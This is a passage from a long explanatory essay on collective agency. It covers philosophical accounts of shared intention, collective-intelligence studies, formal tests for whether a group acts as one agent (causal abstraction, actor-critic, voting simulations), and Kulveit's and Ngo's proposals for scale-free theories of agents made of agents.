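List and Pettit start from the group. Other philosophers and economists start from what goes on in the members' minds when they act together.

Michael Bratman's account, set out most fully in *Shared Agency* (2014), builds shared intention from individual plans, without positing a further mind that holds the intention. Two people who share an intention to paint a house each intend that they paint it, and each intends this to happen through both of their intentions and through detailed plans that fit together. All of this is common knowledge between them. If one plans to paint the whole house red and the other plans to paint it all blue, and neither will adjust, they don't share the intention.

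Margaret Gilbert argued in *On Social Facts* (1989) that accounts based on interlocking intentions leave out what people owe each other. If two people are walking together and one turns back without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Gilbert attributes this entitlement to a *joint commitment*, which the walkers make together and neither can cancel alone. The commitment makes them a "plural subject", which can hold a belief that no member personally holds.

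In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007), Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden start from a puzzle in game theory. Two players choose High or Low without talking. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low and nothing if they differ. Individual reasoning doesn't always lead to High, even though it seems the obvious choice. A player who asks "what should I do?" should choose High only if the other is more than one-third likely to choose it, and the other player faces the same problem. Both choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low. A player who asks "what should *we* do?" sees that the pair does best if both choose High, so she chooses it. Gold and Sugden call this *team reasoning*, and they count an intention as collective when people reach it this way.

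Kirk Ludwig argues in *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) and a second volume on institutions that there are no group agents. On his account, "They carried the sofa" means that several people each contributed to the sofa's movement, and the sentence can be true without a further agent called "they". When a spokesperson announces a company's decision, her words count as the company's because other people have given her the role of speaking for it. Manuel Velasquez made a related objection to corporate agency. As Fourie (2026) summarises it in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, a corporation's acts always originate in its members, and the corporation has intentions only in an "as if" sense.

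### A policy that nobody endorses

Suppose our bakery firm has a rule that staff must throw away unsold bread at closing time rather than sell it cheaply the next day. The founders who made the rule have retired. Every current employee, including the managers, thinks it is a mistake, but they all follow it because it is in the handbook. Does the firm intend to throw the bread away?

| Account | Does the firm intend it? | What the answer depends on |
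|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit | Yes | The rule guides what the firm does and fits its other attitudes |
| Gilbert | Yes | Employees are jointly committed to following the handbook |
| Bratman | Not as a shared intention to throw bread away | Whether employees accept the procedure that produced the rule |
| Gold and Sugden | Probably not | Nobody who asked what the firm should do would choose this rule |
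| Ludwig | Only as a way of speaking | The roles, decisions and expectations of individuals |

Two of these answers are less certain than they seem. In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman extends his theory to organisations and allows that an institution can have intentions produced by procedures its participants accept, even if they dislike the result. Team reasoners might also decide that the firm does best if everyone follows the handbook until the board changes it, in which case they would throw the bread away as a team.

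Bratman, Gilbert, and Gold and Sugden disagree about which attitudes the bakery's employees must have to hold the policy jointly. Ludwig disagrees with List and Pettit about whether anything exists besides the employees that could have a policy, though he can accept all the same facts about the bakery.

We learn more by changing the circumstances than by asking who endorses the rule. Suppose the price of flour doubles and the waste starts to cost the firm its profits. If the rise shows up in the accounts and leads to a review, and the board then drops the rule, the firm has responded to new information in line with its goal. Beer's viable system model assigns this job to Systems 3, 4 and 5. If the staff go on throwing bread away until the firm is bankrupt, the rule was only a habit that continued after the people who made it had gone. The firm that drops the rule fits List and Pettit's conditions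 much better than the one that goes bankrupt, although both behaved the same way before the price rise.

### Are some groups more intelligent than others?

Psychologists have also looked for a general ability that might belong to a group as a whole. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources.

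Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of two studies, with 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores and the next factor for only 18%. In the second, with 152 groups, the first factor accounted for 44%. A group's score on this factor was only weakly correlated with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of its highest-scoring member (0.19). It was more strongly correlated with how well members read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41).

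Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson challenged this in a 2017 reanalysis, *The Structure of Group Task Performance*. They argued that the evidence from this and later studies was too weak to support a general factor, that the factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks, and that some of the correlations could have arisen because groups made little effort.

Part of the dispute is about how to interpret the 43% figure. In the first study, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28. If a single ability contributed equally to five tasks and produced that correlation, it would explain 28% of the variation in each. The usual calculation gives the first factor a share of (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42%, because it also includes variation specific to each task, and the share would be 20% even if the five tasks were completely unrelated.

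In *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), Christoph Riedl and colleagues pooled much more data, from 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and it predicted performance on further tasks. The original pattern is therefore unlikely to have been an accident of small samples. How the members worked together mattered more than how skilled they were individually. However, two of the researchers had also worked on the 2010 paper, so this wasn't an independent replication. Finding a general factor also doesn't show what causes it. Groups of conscientious people, for example, might do better at everything because they try harder.

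Even a large general factor wouldn't make these groups agents. The experimenters chose the goals, most of the groups had no past or future together, and nobody tested whether a group kept to its views from one task to the next. Three strangers can solve puzzles very well for an hour without forming any lasting attitudes as a group, while a badly run ministry may do everything slowly and still hold a consistent policy for decades.

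### Agency from the ties within a group

The results on collective intelligence suggest that much depends on how members treat each other. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, makes such ties part of the definition of group action. He starts from a logic with two basic expressions: *E*ᵢ*φ* means that agent *i* brings about the outcome *φ*, and *A*ᵢ*φ* means that *i* tries to. Agent *i* successfully assists agent *j* when

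$$[i:j]\,\varphi \;=\; E_i(A_j\varphi \to \varphi)\;\wedge\;A_j\varphi$$

In words, *j* tries to achieve *φ*, and *i* makes sure that if *j* tries, *φ* happens. So *φ* happens, though neither needs to have brought it about alone.

A *cohesion network* is a list of who must help whom. The helpers and the helped may be individuals or smaller subgroups. Every member of the group must appear in the network, but the group as a whole cannot. The group brings about an outcome if, in at least one permitted network, every helper successfully helps those it is required to help. Because the whole group never appears in its own definition, every statement about what a group does reduces to statements about what individuals do and try to do.

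Suppose three people lift a piano that no two of them could lift. If the network requires each to help the other two, the group lifts the piano when all three try and, if the other two try, each one's effort ensures that the piano rises. Suppose a fourth person then rests a hand on the lid. His touch doesn't ensure anything, so under a network that requires each of the four to help the others, the three lifted the piano but the four did not. Troquard criticises earlier logics for going to one of two extremes. Some credited every larger group that contained the lifters, while others never credited a larger group, even when its extra members had helped.

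He also applies the logic to the *Peanuts* comic strips in which Lucy holds a football for Charlie Brown to kick. When Charlie tries, Lucy pulls the ball away, so she hasn't ensured that he will kick it if he tries. In one strip she spoils the kick by holding the ball too tightly. The logic treats both failures alike because it represents whether her help succeeded, not whether she meant well.

On this account, the bakery staff throw the bread away as a group if they all try to get it done and help each other do it, whatever they think of the rule. The group needs no shared intention and needn't even be aware of a common goal. We can therefore use the logic to determine whether a group did a particular thing, but not whether it has the lasting beliefs or goals that List and Pettit's conditions require. Whether a group counts as having acted also depends on which networks the person using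 the logic permits. Troquard concedes that his treatment of trying is too simple, since a group tries to do something only if every member does.

### What agency doesn't settle

Calling an organisation an agent leaves open whether it is responsible for what it does, whether the law treats it as a person and whether it is conscious. List treats moral agency as more demanding than having goals and acting on them. He uses the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed almost 200 people, to show why responsibility matters. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that holding the company itself responsible could have closed that gap. The law confers legal personhood. Fourie points out that newborn babies have it although they can't make contracts, and a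 criminal gang might meet List and Pettit's conditions without having it. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2016) argues tentatively that group agents are not conscious. He draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a unified whole.

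## How can one test whether a group behaves as one agent?

Most accounts of organisations depend on what the members believe, intend or owe each other, which outsiders can seldom observe. We can avoid this problem with a behavioural test, in which we treat the group as a single agent, predict what it will do, and check the predictions, especially when circumstances change. Researchers first developed such tests for individual agents.

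### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. A *device* is a rule that maps what the system senses to what it does. An *agent* is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. There are many possible devices and many possible agents, and each gives some probability to the behaviour we observed. If we average these probabilities within each class and start from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

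$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{agent})}{P(y \mid x, \text{agent}) + P(y \mid x, \text{device})}$$

where *x* is what the system sensed and *y* is what it did.

Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground, because the wish doesn't explain the shape of the path. But "it wants to win" works better than a mechanical description for the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because it is much shorter than the very long list of numbers that makes up the mechanical description. A thermostat is again a borderline case.

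The researchers tried the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four balloons. Their devices chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the cell in front. Their agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons, and sometimes made mistakes. The reported scores imply these odds:

| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
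| Went straight to a balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |
| Headed for one balloon, then another, if agents can't change goals | About a trillion to 1 for a device |
| The same path, if agents can change goals | Hundreds of trillions to 1 for an agent |

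The last two rows show that the result depends on which agents the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

We could apply the calculation to a group by treating its members' joint actions as the output of one system. But the calculation uses only what the system did. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a rock exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock does what an agent would do if it wanted to stop the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

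### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* tests for agency by changing the consequences of a system's actions and checking whether its policy changes. Suppose a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time if it tries to go right and 30% if it tries to go left.

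If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should start going left. It should also go left if we leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The changes have to last for many trials, because the mouse can't respond to changes it doesn't know about.

To find out what the mouse wants, we can run a further experiment in which it gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to getting the cheese.

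This procedure can find several agents in one system, but it mistakes agents that share a goal for a single agent. Suppose a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it can learn about only by watching what the person does. The robot and the person make separate decisions based on different information, but the procedure assigns all the decisions to one agent because they serve the same utility. *Discovering Agents* counts this as an error. A test for collective agents must be able to distinguish a group that acts as one agent from several agents that merely share a goal.

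### Policies as variables

Jørgensen and colleagues build such a test from *causal games*, which are diagrams of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing how they influence one another. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism of the mouse's decision is its policy, and that of its position is the slipperiness of the ice. Mechanisms are variables too, so one can depend on another, as the mouse's policy depends on how slippery the ice is.

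To decide whether a mechanism is an agent, we need a utility function *U* and a notion of rationality. The usual notion is best response. Let a *context* *c* be any setting of all the other mechanisms, and let *π*(*c*) be the policy that the mechanism adopts in that context. The mechanism is an agent with utility *U* if

$$\pi(c) \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U \mid \pi', c\,\right] \quad \text{for every context } c$$

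The policy must be among the best available in every context, including contexts that occur only if an experimenter creates them.

This definition alone counts everything as an agent, even a rock, because a constant *U* fits any behaviour, as the zero reward does in inverse reinforcement learning. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two contexts. This excludes the rock, which does the same thing in every context.

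The condition is too weak. A mechanism that changes its policy haphazardly still counts as a non-trivial agent, because every policy is a best response under a constant utility function. A useful test therefore also needs a utility function that makes some policies worse than others.

### Matching two levels

To test a group, we need a detailed model of the members and a simpler one in which the group makes a single decision. Jørgensen and colleagues connect the two models through *causal abstraction*, which requires the simple model to give the same answers as the detailed one about interventions as well as observations. One function, *τ*, summarises the detailed variables *V* as high-level variables *V*\*. Another, *ω*, translates each intervention *y* on the members' level into an intervention on the group's level. The models match if

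$$P_{\text{members}}\left(\tau(V) \mid \mathrm{do}(y)\right) = P_{\text{group}}\left(V^* \mid \mathrm{do}(\omega(y))\right)$$

for every intervention that has a translation, and also when we don't intervene. If a model has several equilibria, the equation has to hold for the whole set of them. The match is *strong* if every possible intervention on the simple model also corresponds to some intervention on the detailed one.

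The two thermostats that share a room illustrate the requirement. Their dials are set to 20 and 22°C, and we model them as one controller with their combined gain and average reference value, 21°C. Turning the second dial up to 24°C corresponds to raising the single controller's reference value to 22°C. If outputs are unlimited and the room would be at 10°C without the thermostats, the two-thermostat and single-controller models both predict that the room will warm from 20.89 to 21.88°C.

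With each output capped at 20 units, the second thermostat is already at full heat, so turning up its dial leaves the room at 20.20°C and the match fails. We might not discover this by watching the room in cold weather, because a single controller with a gain of 50 and a reference of 20.4°C would produce the same temperatures as the capped pair.

On this account, a group is a collective agent if a simpler model, in which the group makes one decision, matches the detailed model, and if the group's policy in the simpler model responds rationally to a utility function. The members don't need to share a goal or know that they belong to a group.

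### The actor and the critic

Many reinforcement-learning programs consist of an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In the simplest version, the actor's payoff is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's payoff is minus the squared difference between that estimate and the actual reward. Neither payoff is the reward itself, and the critic's payoff is the same whether it correctly predicts a low reward or a high one.

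Suppose there are two actions and two states of the world. Action 1 leads to the good state 70% of the time, and action 0 leads to it 20% of the time. The good state brings a reward 90% of the time, and the bad state 10% of the time. Action 1 is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, while action 0 is worth 0.26. The critic learns these values, and the actor chooses action 1.

If we swap the rewards of the two states, action 1 is worth 0.34 and action 0 is worth 0.74. The critic revises its estimates and the actor switches to action 0. If we freeze the critic before the swap, the actor keeps choosing action 1, since it responds only to the critic's estimates. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that for any transition and reward probabilities, the pair chooses exactly as a single reward-maximising agent would. The single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.

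The result settles whether the program has an incentive to influence the state of the world. A modeller who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that it has none. *Discovering Agents* had already included the single-agent diagram but hadn't shown that it was valid.

The proof relies on the critic estimating the value of both actions correctly, including the one the actor doesn't take. The critic's payoff doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the actor keeps choosing action 1 after we swap the rewards. The critic learns that action 1 is now worth 0.34 but keeps its old estimate of 0.26 for action 0. Each part is then responding as well as it can to the other, but the pair earns 0.34 when it could earn 0.74, so it isn't maximising reward. A real program has to try both actions now and then for the single-agent description to hold.

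The single-agent model also leaves out the critic, so it can't represent freezing the critic. It therefore matches the program under changes to the world, but not under damage to the program's parts. Models of many familiar agents have the same limit. For example, we can predict what a healthy person will do from her goals, but we can't predict the effects of a stroke that way.

### Why a common goal isn't enough

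The High and Low game from the discussion of team reasoning shows why two agents with the same payoff may fail the test. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a game with the same structure. If each player gives a best response to the other, they may settle on both High or both Low. A single agent choosing for both players would always pick High for both, because that gives the higher payoff. Both Low is therefore possible in the detailed model with two players but not in the simple model with one agent, so the players are not a collective agent.

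The result changes if the players reason differently. Under *first-mover rationality*, each player chooses as if the other will respond to its choice. Each expects the other to respond to High with High, so both choose High, and the pair matches the single agent. The payoffs and available actions are the same in both cases, so the pair is one agent because the players' way of reasoning reliably leads them to the outcome best for both.

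### When the members respond to nothing

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot be non-trivial collective agents. Their proposition starts from a strong match between the two models and makes two assumptions:

- The members' mechanisms are independent, meaning that each member keeps the same policy whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
- The summary of what the group's decision depends on loses no information, so different detailed situations always have different summaries.

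Because the match is strong, every context for the group results from some intervention on the detailed model. The members follow the same policies under all these interventions, so they respond in the same way to what they sense. Since the summary loses nothing, the group's policy in the simple model is also the same in every context, and the group fails the condition for non-triviality.

The summary must be lossless, because a lossy one can make a fixed rule look like adaptation. Suppose several thermostats always switch on below 15°C, and we record only whether a room is "cool" (below 20°C) or "warm". In a mild month, 20% of the cool readings are below 15°C. In a harsh month, 80% are. Our summary would show the thermostats heating cool rooms 20% of the time in the mild month and 80% of the time in the harsh one, as if they had adapted to the weather, even though their rule never changed.

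The proposition shows only that a group is not an agent if its members do not adapt. If they do adapt, the group may or may not be an agent, and we have to test which.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Tactical voting raised the question of whether a voting rule can make a group predictable as a single agent. To measure this, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen *i* of country *c* has the utility

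$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q^2$$

where *q*ᶜ is the country's pollution and *Q* is the total for all five. The interventions lower the citizens' values of *a*, as a tax or a campaign might.

In the detailed model, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium in which every citizen is a player. In the simple model, the only players are the five countries, each with a utility function of the same form and its own constants *A*, *B* and *D*. A country's best choice is then

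$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q$$

The researchers estimated *D*/*B* by intervening on the citizens of other countries and observing the response. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate interventions on all the citizens into a value of *A*/*B* for each country, and tested it on 500 other examples.

They compared three voting rules. Under the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) rule, payments give citizens an incentive to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country chooses the median of the citizens' preferred levels. Under random dictatorship, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

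Suppose three citizens want pollution levels of 1, 2 and 6, care equally about missing their ideals, and ignore other countries. The VCG rule gives the average, 3, and median voting gives 2. If a campaign lowers the third citizen's ideal from 6 to 3, the VCG result falls to 2 and the median stays the same. Under either rule, the country behaves like an agent with a definite ideal before and after the campaign, whereas under random dictatorship its ideal depends on which citizen is drawn.

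The baseline in the simulation was a prediction that the interventions would change nothing. Each error is the average absolute error in pollution, summed over the five countries.

| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the collective-agent model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Reduction in error | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

With VCG voting, the country's total utility has exactly the form that the simple model assumes, so a perfect translation would have no error. The remaining error of 0.062 must come from the learning. Some of the error for median voting may also come from the learning.

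The result for random dictatorship is even harder to interpret. The network had no information about which citizen would win the draw, so it couldn't have predicted individual outcomes well. But it could have matched the baseline by giving the same suitable answer every time. It did worse because it failed to learn this, probably because it fitted chance patterns in the draws. In any one draw, the country does behave like one agent, its dictator, but its goal can change from one draw to the next.

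The good results also need some caution, because for any set of pollution levels, we can find country preferences that make those levels the equilibrium by setting *A*/*B* to 2(*q* + *QD*/*B*). Some translation would make the simple model fit perfectly even if an arbitrary list of numbers determined how much each country polluted after each intervention. The low error for median voting therefore partly shows that a network can learn the translation from 1,000 examples. A stricter test would let a country's preferences depend only on interventions on its own citizens, then check how the country responds to changes elsewhere.

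The baseline is also easy to beat, because a model that treated each country as a device might predict the effects of interventions as well as the collective-agent model does. The collective-agent model is still useful if it predicts almost as well as the full model of the citizens in cases where the full equilibrium would take too long to compute, or where we can't look inside the countries.

### Choices the tester has to make

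How the members reason is partly an empirical question. In the High and Low game, we could test whether the players treat each other's choices as fixed or expect a response. But the tester chooses the standard of rationality for the group as a whole. Jørgensen and colleagues allow looser standards than best response, such as coming close to the best result, which suits learners that never quite reach an equilibrium. Because more groups count as agents under a looser standard, the tester should choose the standard before seeing the results.

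The choice of summary variables matters just as much. *Discovering Agents* recommends variables that we know how to measure and change, and whose values don't rule each other out by definition. For example, a country's total pollution and its pollution per head make a poor pair because, with a fixed population, we can't change one while holding the other constant.

The translation between levels needs limits too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studied this problem in the search for simple algorithms inside neural networks. If the mapping between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network perfectly. In experiments, algorithms matched even untrained networks with random weights almost perfectly. The learned mappings also worked on new data, so success on new data doesn't show that a mapping is meaningful. Restricting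 the mapping to simple functions helps if we have reason to think the true relation is simple. Otherwise we have to weigh the mapping's accuracy against its simplicity.

How much error is acceptable depends on the use. An error of 0.142 may be acceptable for forecasting total pollution but not for enforcing a strict limit. The error is also an average over the interventions tested, which were mild: they lowered each citizen's *a* by at most 0.1, from starting values between 0.35 and 0.65. Voters might respond quite differently to a tax that removed most of the benefit of polluting.

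### Is the verdict arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues argue that agency always depends on a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that the observer brings to the system. They start from four properties that an agent must have and argue that each requires a separate commitment.

| Property | What the observer has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary | What is inside the system | A stick may be part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings |
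| Being the source of its actions | Which causal variables to include | If we leave out the mouse's decision, its position looks like the decision |
| A goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C could have the goal of outputting 20°C |
| Adaptation | Which changes count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule stays the same |

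Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard similarly argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by looking for goals in a system's internal states.

Whether a group behaves as one agent can depend on the frame, meaning the choice of variables, goal and interventions, without being arbitrary. Similarly, a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the platform, but we can still get either speed wrong. Once we have fixed the frame, it is a fact that the capped thermostats fail to match a single controller at 21°C.

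The comparison with speed is limited because physics has exact rules for converting measurements between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither defined their frames mathematically nor formally proved their claim. Causal abstraction fills part of this gap by specifying when a detailed description and a simple one agree. The actor and the critic are two agents in one model and a single agent in the other, and the proof shows that the two descriptions are compatible.

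Some frames are also better than others. A frame that leaves out the critic's errors will give wrong predictions about a program that has stopped trying new actions. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, though they leave open which principle is best.

Some arbitrariness remains when two frames predict equally well but lead to different conclusions about whether there is an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues show this with the mouse example. The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent if the model represents the ice and the cheese's location as mechanisms, but not if it represents them as ordinary variables, although the two models are essentially the same. Their measure works with ordinary variables and gives a degree instead of a yes or no, based on how well assuming a goal predicts the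 system's decisions. This removes the need to choose between mechanisms and ordinary variables, but we still have to choose which variables to include.

We also have to choose how long to observe the group. The bakery's rule about unsold bread may look like a fixed habit over a week, but not over two years in which the board reviews it. Both descriptions are correct, and the one we need depends on whether we want to predict what the bakery will do next week or in two years.

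### The test, step by step

Suppose we want to know whether a cooperative of apple growers, which sets one price for all its members, behaves as one agent.

1. Choose the group's boundary, the period and the variables. For the cooperative, these could be its current members, one year, and its price, costs and sales. Use only variables that you can measure and change.
2. Write down a goal and a standard of rationality. The goal might be the highest joint profit, and the standard a price within 2% of the best one. Reject any goal that makes all policies equally good.
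3. Decide how changes to the members translate into changes to the group. If one grower in ten has to pay £1 more per crate and all have equal harvests, the cooperative's average cost rises by 10p. Don't let the translation depend on events outside the group.
4. Change the consequences of the group's actions and give the members time to find out. For example, a large customer could start refusing to pay above a certain price. If no change of this kind ever alters how the group sets its price, stop, because you have no evidence of a non-trivial agent.
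5. Change the members as well, by raising some growers' costs or replacing the manager.
6. Predict the effects of changes that you haven't used to fit the model. Compare the single-agent model with one in which the group follows a fixed rule, such as adding 20% to its costs, and with a forecast of no change.
7. Repeat the analysis on two simulated groups, one that acts as a single agent by design and one that doesn't. Errors on the first come from your method. If the second also passes, your translation is too flexible.
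8. Report the result together with your choices. For example, "over one year, and for cost changes of up to 20%, the cooperative sets its price like a single agent that maximises joint profit."

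## Can one theory describe agents at every level?

Cells, ant colonies, committees and voting countries have each needed their own theory so far. Kulveit wants a single theory to cover them all, so that the same mathematics could describe a person, a company or a part of a mind. He calls its subject *hierarchical agency*.

### What the theory should do

Before game theory, military strategists, gamblers and writers on ethics each understood something about conflict and cooperation, but few people expected mathematics to unify what they knew. Kulveit thinks that knowledge about agents made of agents is scattered in the same way. He asks three things of a theory:

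- The members and the collective are objects of the same mathematical type.
- The theory can express real situations, such as a conflict between levels, or a collective that gains agency at its members' expense.
- The objects represent intentionality, meaning something like beliefs and goals.

The requirement about types rules out the most theories. Suppose a theory describes five employees voting, and the result is a contract. A contract has no preferences and can't vote, so the theory can't then describe five such groups forming a company. If the employees' preferences instead combine into a department's preferences, we can apply the same rule to departments and then to companies. A theory that works this way is *scale-free*.

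Kulveit finds active inference promising because it expresses everything as beliefs, at every level. Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* are another candidate, but they suit actions better than beliefs or goals. Kulveit would also like a way to define when a whole is kind to its parts. For example, some people suppress many of their own motives, while others look for ways to accommodate them all. An AI system with separate parts for being helpful and being harmless might face the same choice.

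One reader objected that economists and psychologists understand complex systems by combining partial tools, not by finding one formalism. Kulveit replied that verbal definitions may become unreliable when we optimize heavily for them. For example, we could train a model to make text less surprising, measuring surprise either with a formula or by asking a language model what seems surprising. He expects the second measure to drift away from what we meant as training continues. This is a good reason to define particular goals mathematically, but it doesn't show that one formalism can cover every level.

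### Harsanyi's theorem

Expected utility theory meets the requirement about types. Suppose that the members and the group all rank gambles by expected utility and agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group respects its members' unanimous views: it prefers one gamble to another if they all do, and is indifferent if they all are. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

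$$U_{\text{group}}(o) = \sum_i w_i\, U_i(o)$$

The group is an expected-utility maximiser like its members, so it can join a larger group on the same terms.

In *Richard Ngo*, his mentor profile for the research-training programme MATS, Ngo complains that existing frameworks describe poorly how agents merge with, threaten and model each other. His objection to treating a group's values as a weighted sum of its members' values starts with Alice and Bob, who each value cakes in proportion to how many they get. Suppose they form a group with ten cakes to hand out. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, every cake adds more to the total when Alice gets it, so she gets all ten. If Bob has the higher weight, he gets them all. With equal weights the group is indifferent between all the splits, and the smallest bribe could decide which one it chooses. No weights make the group prefer five each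 to every other split. The group also can't prefer a coin toss for all ten cakes to both of its possible results, because it values the toss at their average.

Several readers thought the example too extreme, since most people value a tenth cake less than a first. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are the logarithms of their numbers of cakes, maximising the sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives Alice six of the ten cakes and Bob four. But if their utilities really are proportional to their numbers of cakes, they shouldn't mind risk. Suppose the group's whole budget would buy 12 cakes for whoever is cheaper to supply that day or 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be cheaper. Splitting the budget equally gives each of them 5.5 cakes on average, but spending it all on the cheaper person gives each an average of 6. More generally, if the group can use lotteries, any arrangement that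 doesn't maximise some weighted sum of their utilities can be replaced by one that both would like better.

Ngo replies that the members may not be able to trust the arrangement that is best in theory. With logarithmic utilities and equal weights, Alice gets five cakes. If she claims to care three times as much as she does, she gets 7.5, and Bob can't easily check whether her claim is true. If they toss a coin for everything, the loser has a reason to back out. A married couple might avoid contradictory decisions by letting one spouse decide everything while considering the other's interests, but the spouse who gives up control would be unwise to agree.

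One reader suggested that two AI systems could replace themselves with successors after both had watched the successors' code being written. Ngo thinks this would work only if the code contained a readable utility function, and a neural network's code doesn't. Alice could also change herself beforehand so that her exaggeration became true. The weighted sum is therefore hard to improve on for agents that can verify each other's goals and commit to a deal, but it is a poor guide for people or today's neural networks.

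### Coalitional agency

Ngo's alternative, *coalitional agency*, treats an agent as a set of members that partly cooperate and partly compete. The members need *incentive-compatible* rules, under which each member does best by following the rules honestly. For example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Neither has to report a utility function, although a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can still exploit that knowledge.

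For a complete agent, Ngo proposes a different mechanism for each kind of disagreement:

| What the members must settle | Mechanism | Why honesty tends to pay |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | A prediction market, where members trade claims about the future | A member who knows better than the market price can profit |
| What to do | An auction for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward | A member who bids more than the plan earns takes a loss |
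| What to value | A vote, for example one that draws a single ballot at random | The drawn ballot decides alone, so voters gain nothing by hiding their favourite |

Suppose one part of a person expects 8 units of reward from going for a run, and another expects 5 from watching television. The first part wins the auction by bidding just over 5. If it rains and the run is worth only 3, the first part loses about 2 units and has less to bid next time. Parts that predict well therefore gain influence without anyone having to judge them.

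Ngo finds some support for the market in Andrew Critch's work on bargaining between agents with different beliefs. Suppose two members have equal weights, but one thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80% and the other thinks it is 20%. They could agree that the first will have 80% of the weight if it rains and 20% if it doesn't, with the rest going to the second. Each then expects 68% of the weight (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) instead of 50%, so both accept.

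Ngo hypothesises that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often arrive at a system like this one. He presents this as tentative and offers no proof. The mechanisms also have gaps. For instance, a member might deliberately overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later. It is also unclear whether a coalition is the same type of object as its members, since Kulveit's example of failure was a vote. Ngo suggests that the market's prices can count as the coalition's beliefs, and the results of its votes as the coalition's goals.

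### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, develop a simpler theory in which they can prove theorems. An agent is a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes. As in active inference, a high probability means both that the agent expects an outcome and that it favours it. Member *i*'s utility for outcome *o* is its *log score*, ln *P*ᵢ(*o*). If we add up the members' utilities with weights *β*ᵢ that sum to 1, and turn the total back into probabilities, we get the *logarithmic pool*:

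$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The group is also a distribution, so it is the same type of object as its members. The alternative is the *linear pool*, the ordinary weighted average of the members' probabilities.

A member gains from joining if its expected log score is higher under the group's distribution than under its own:

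$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ln P_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\ln P_i]$$

Here are two members with equal weights who agree that outcome C is by far the most likely but disagree about A and B:

| | A | B | C | Change in each member's expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | |
| Member 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.0491 | 0.0491 | 0.9018 | +0.0012 |
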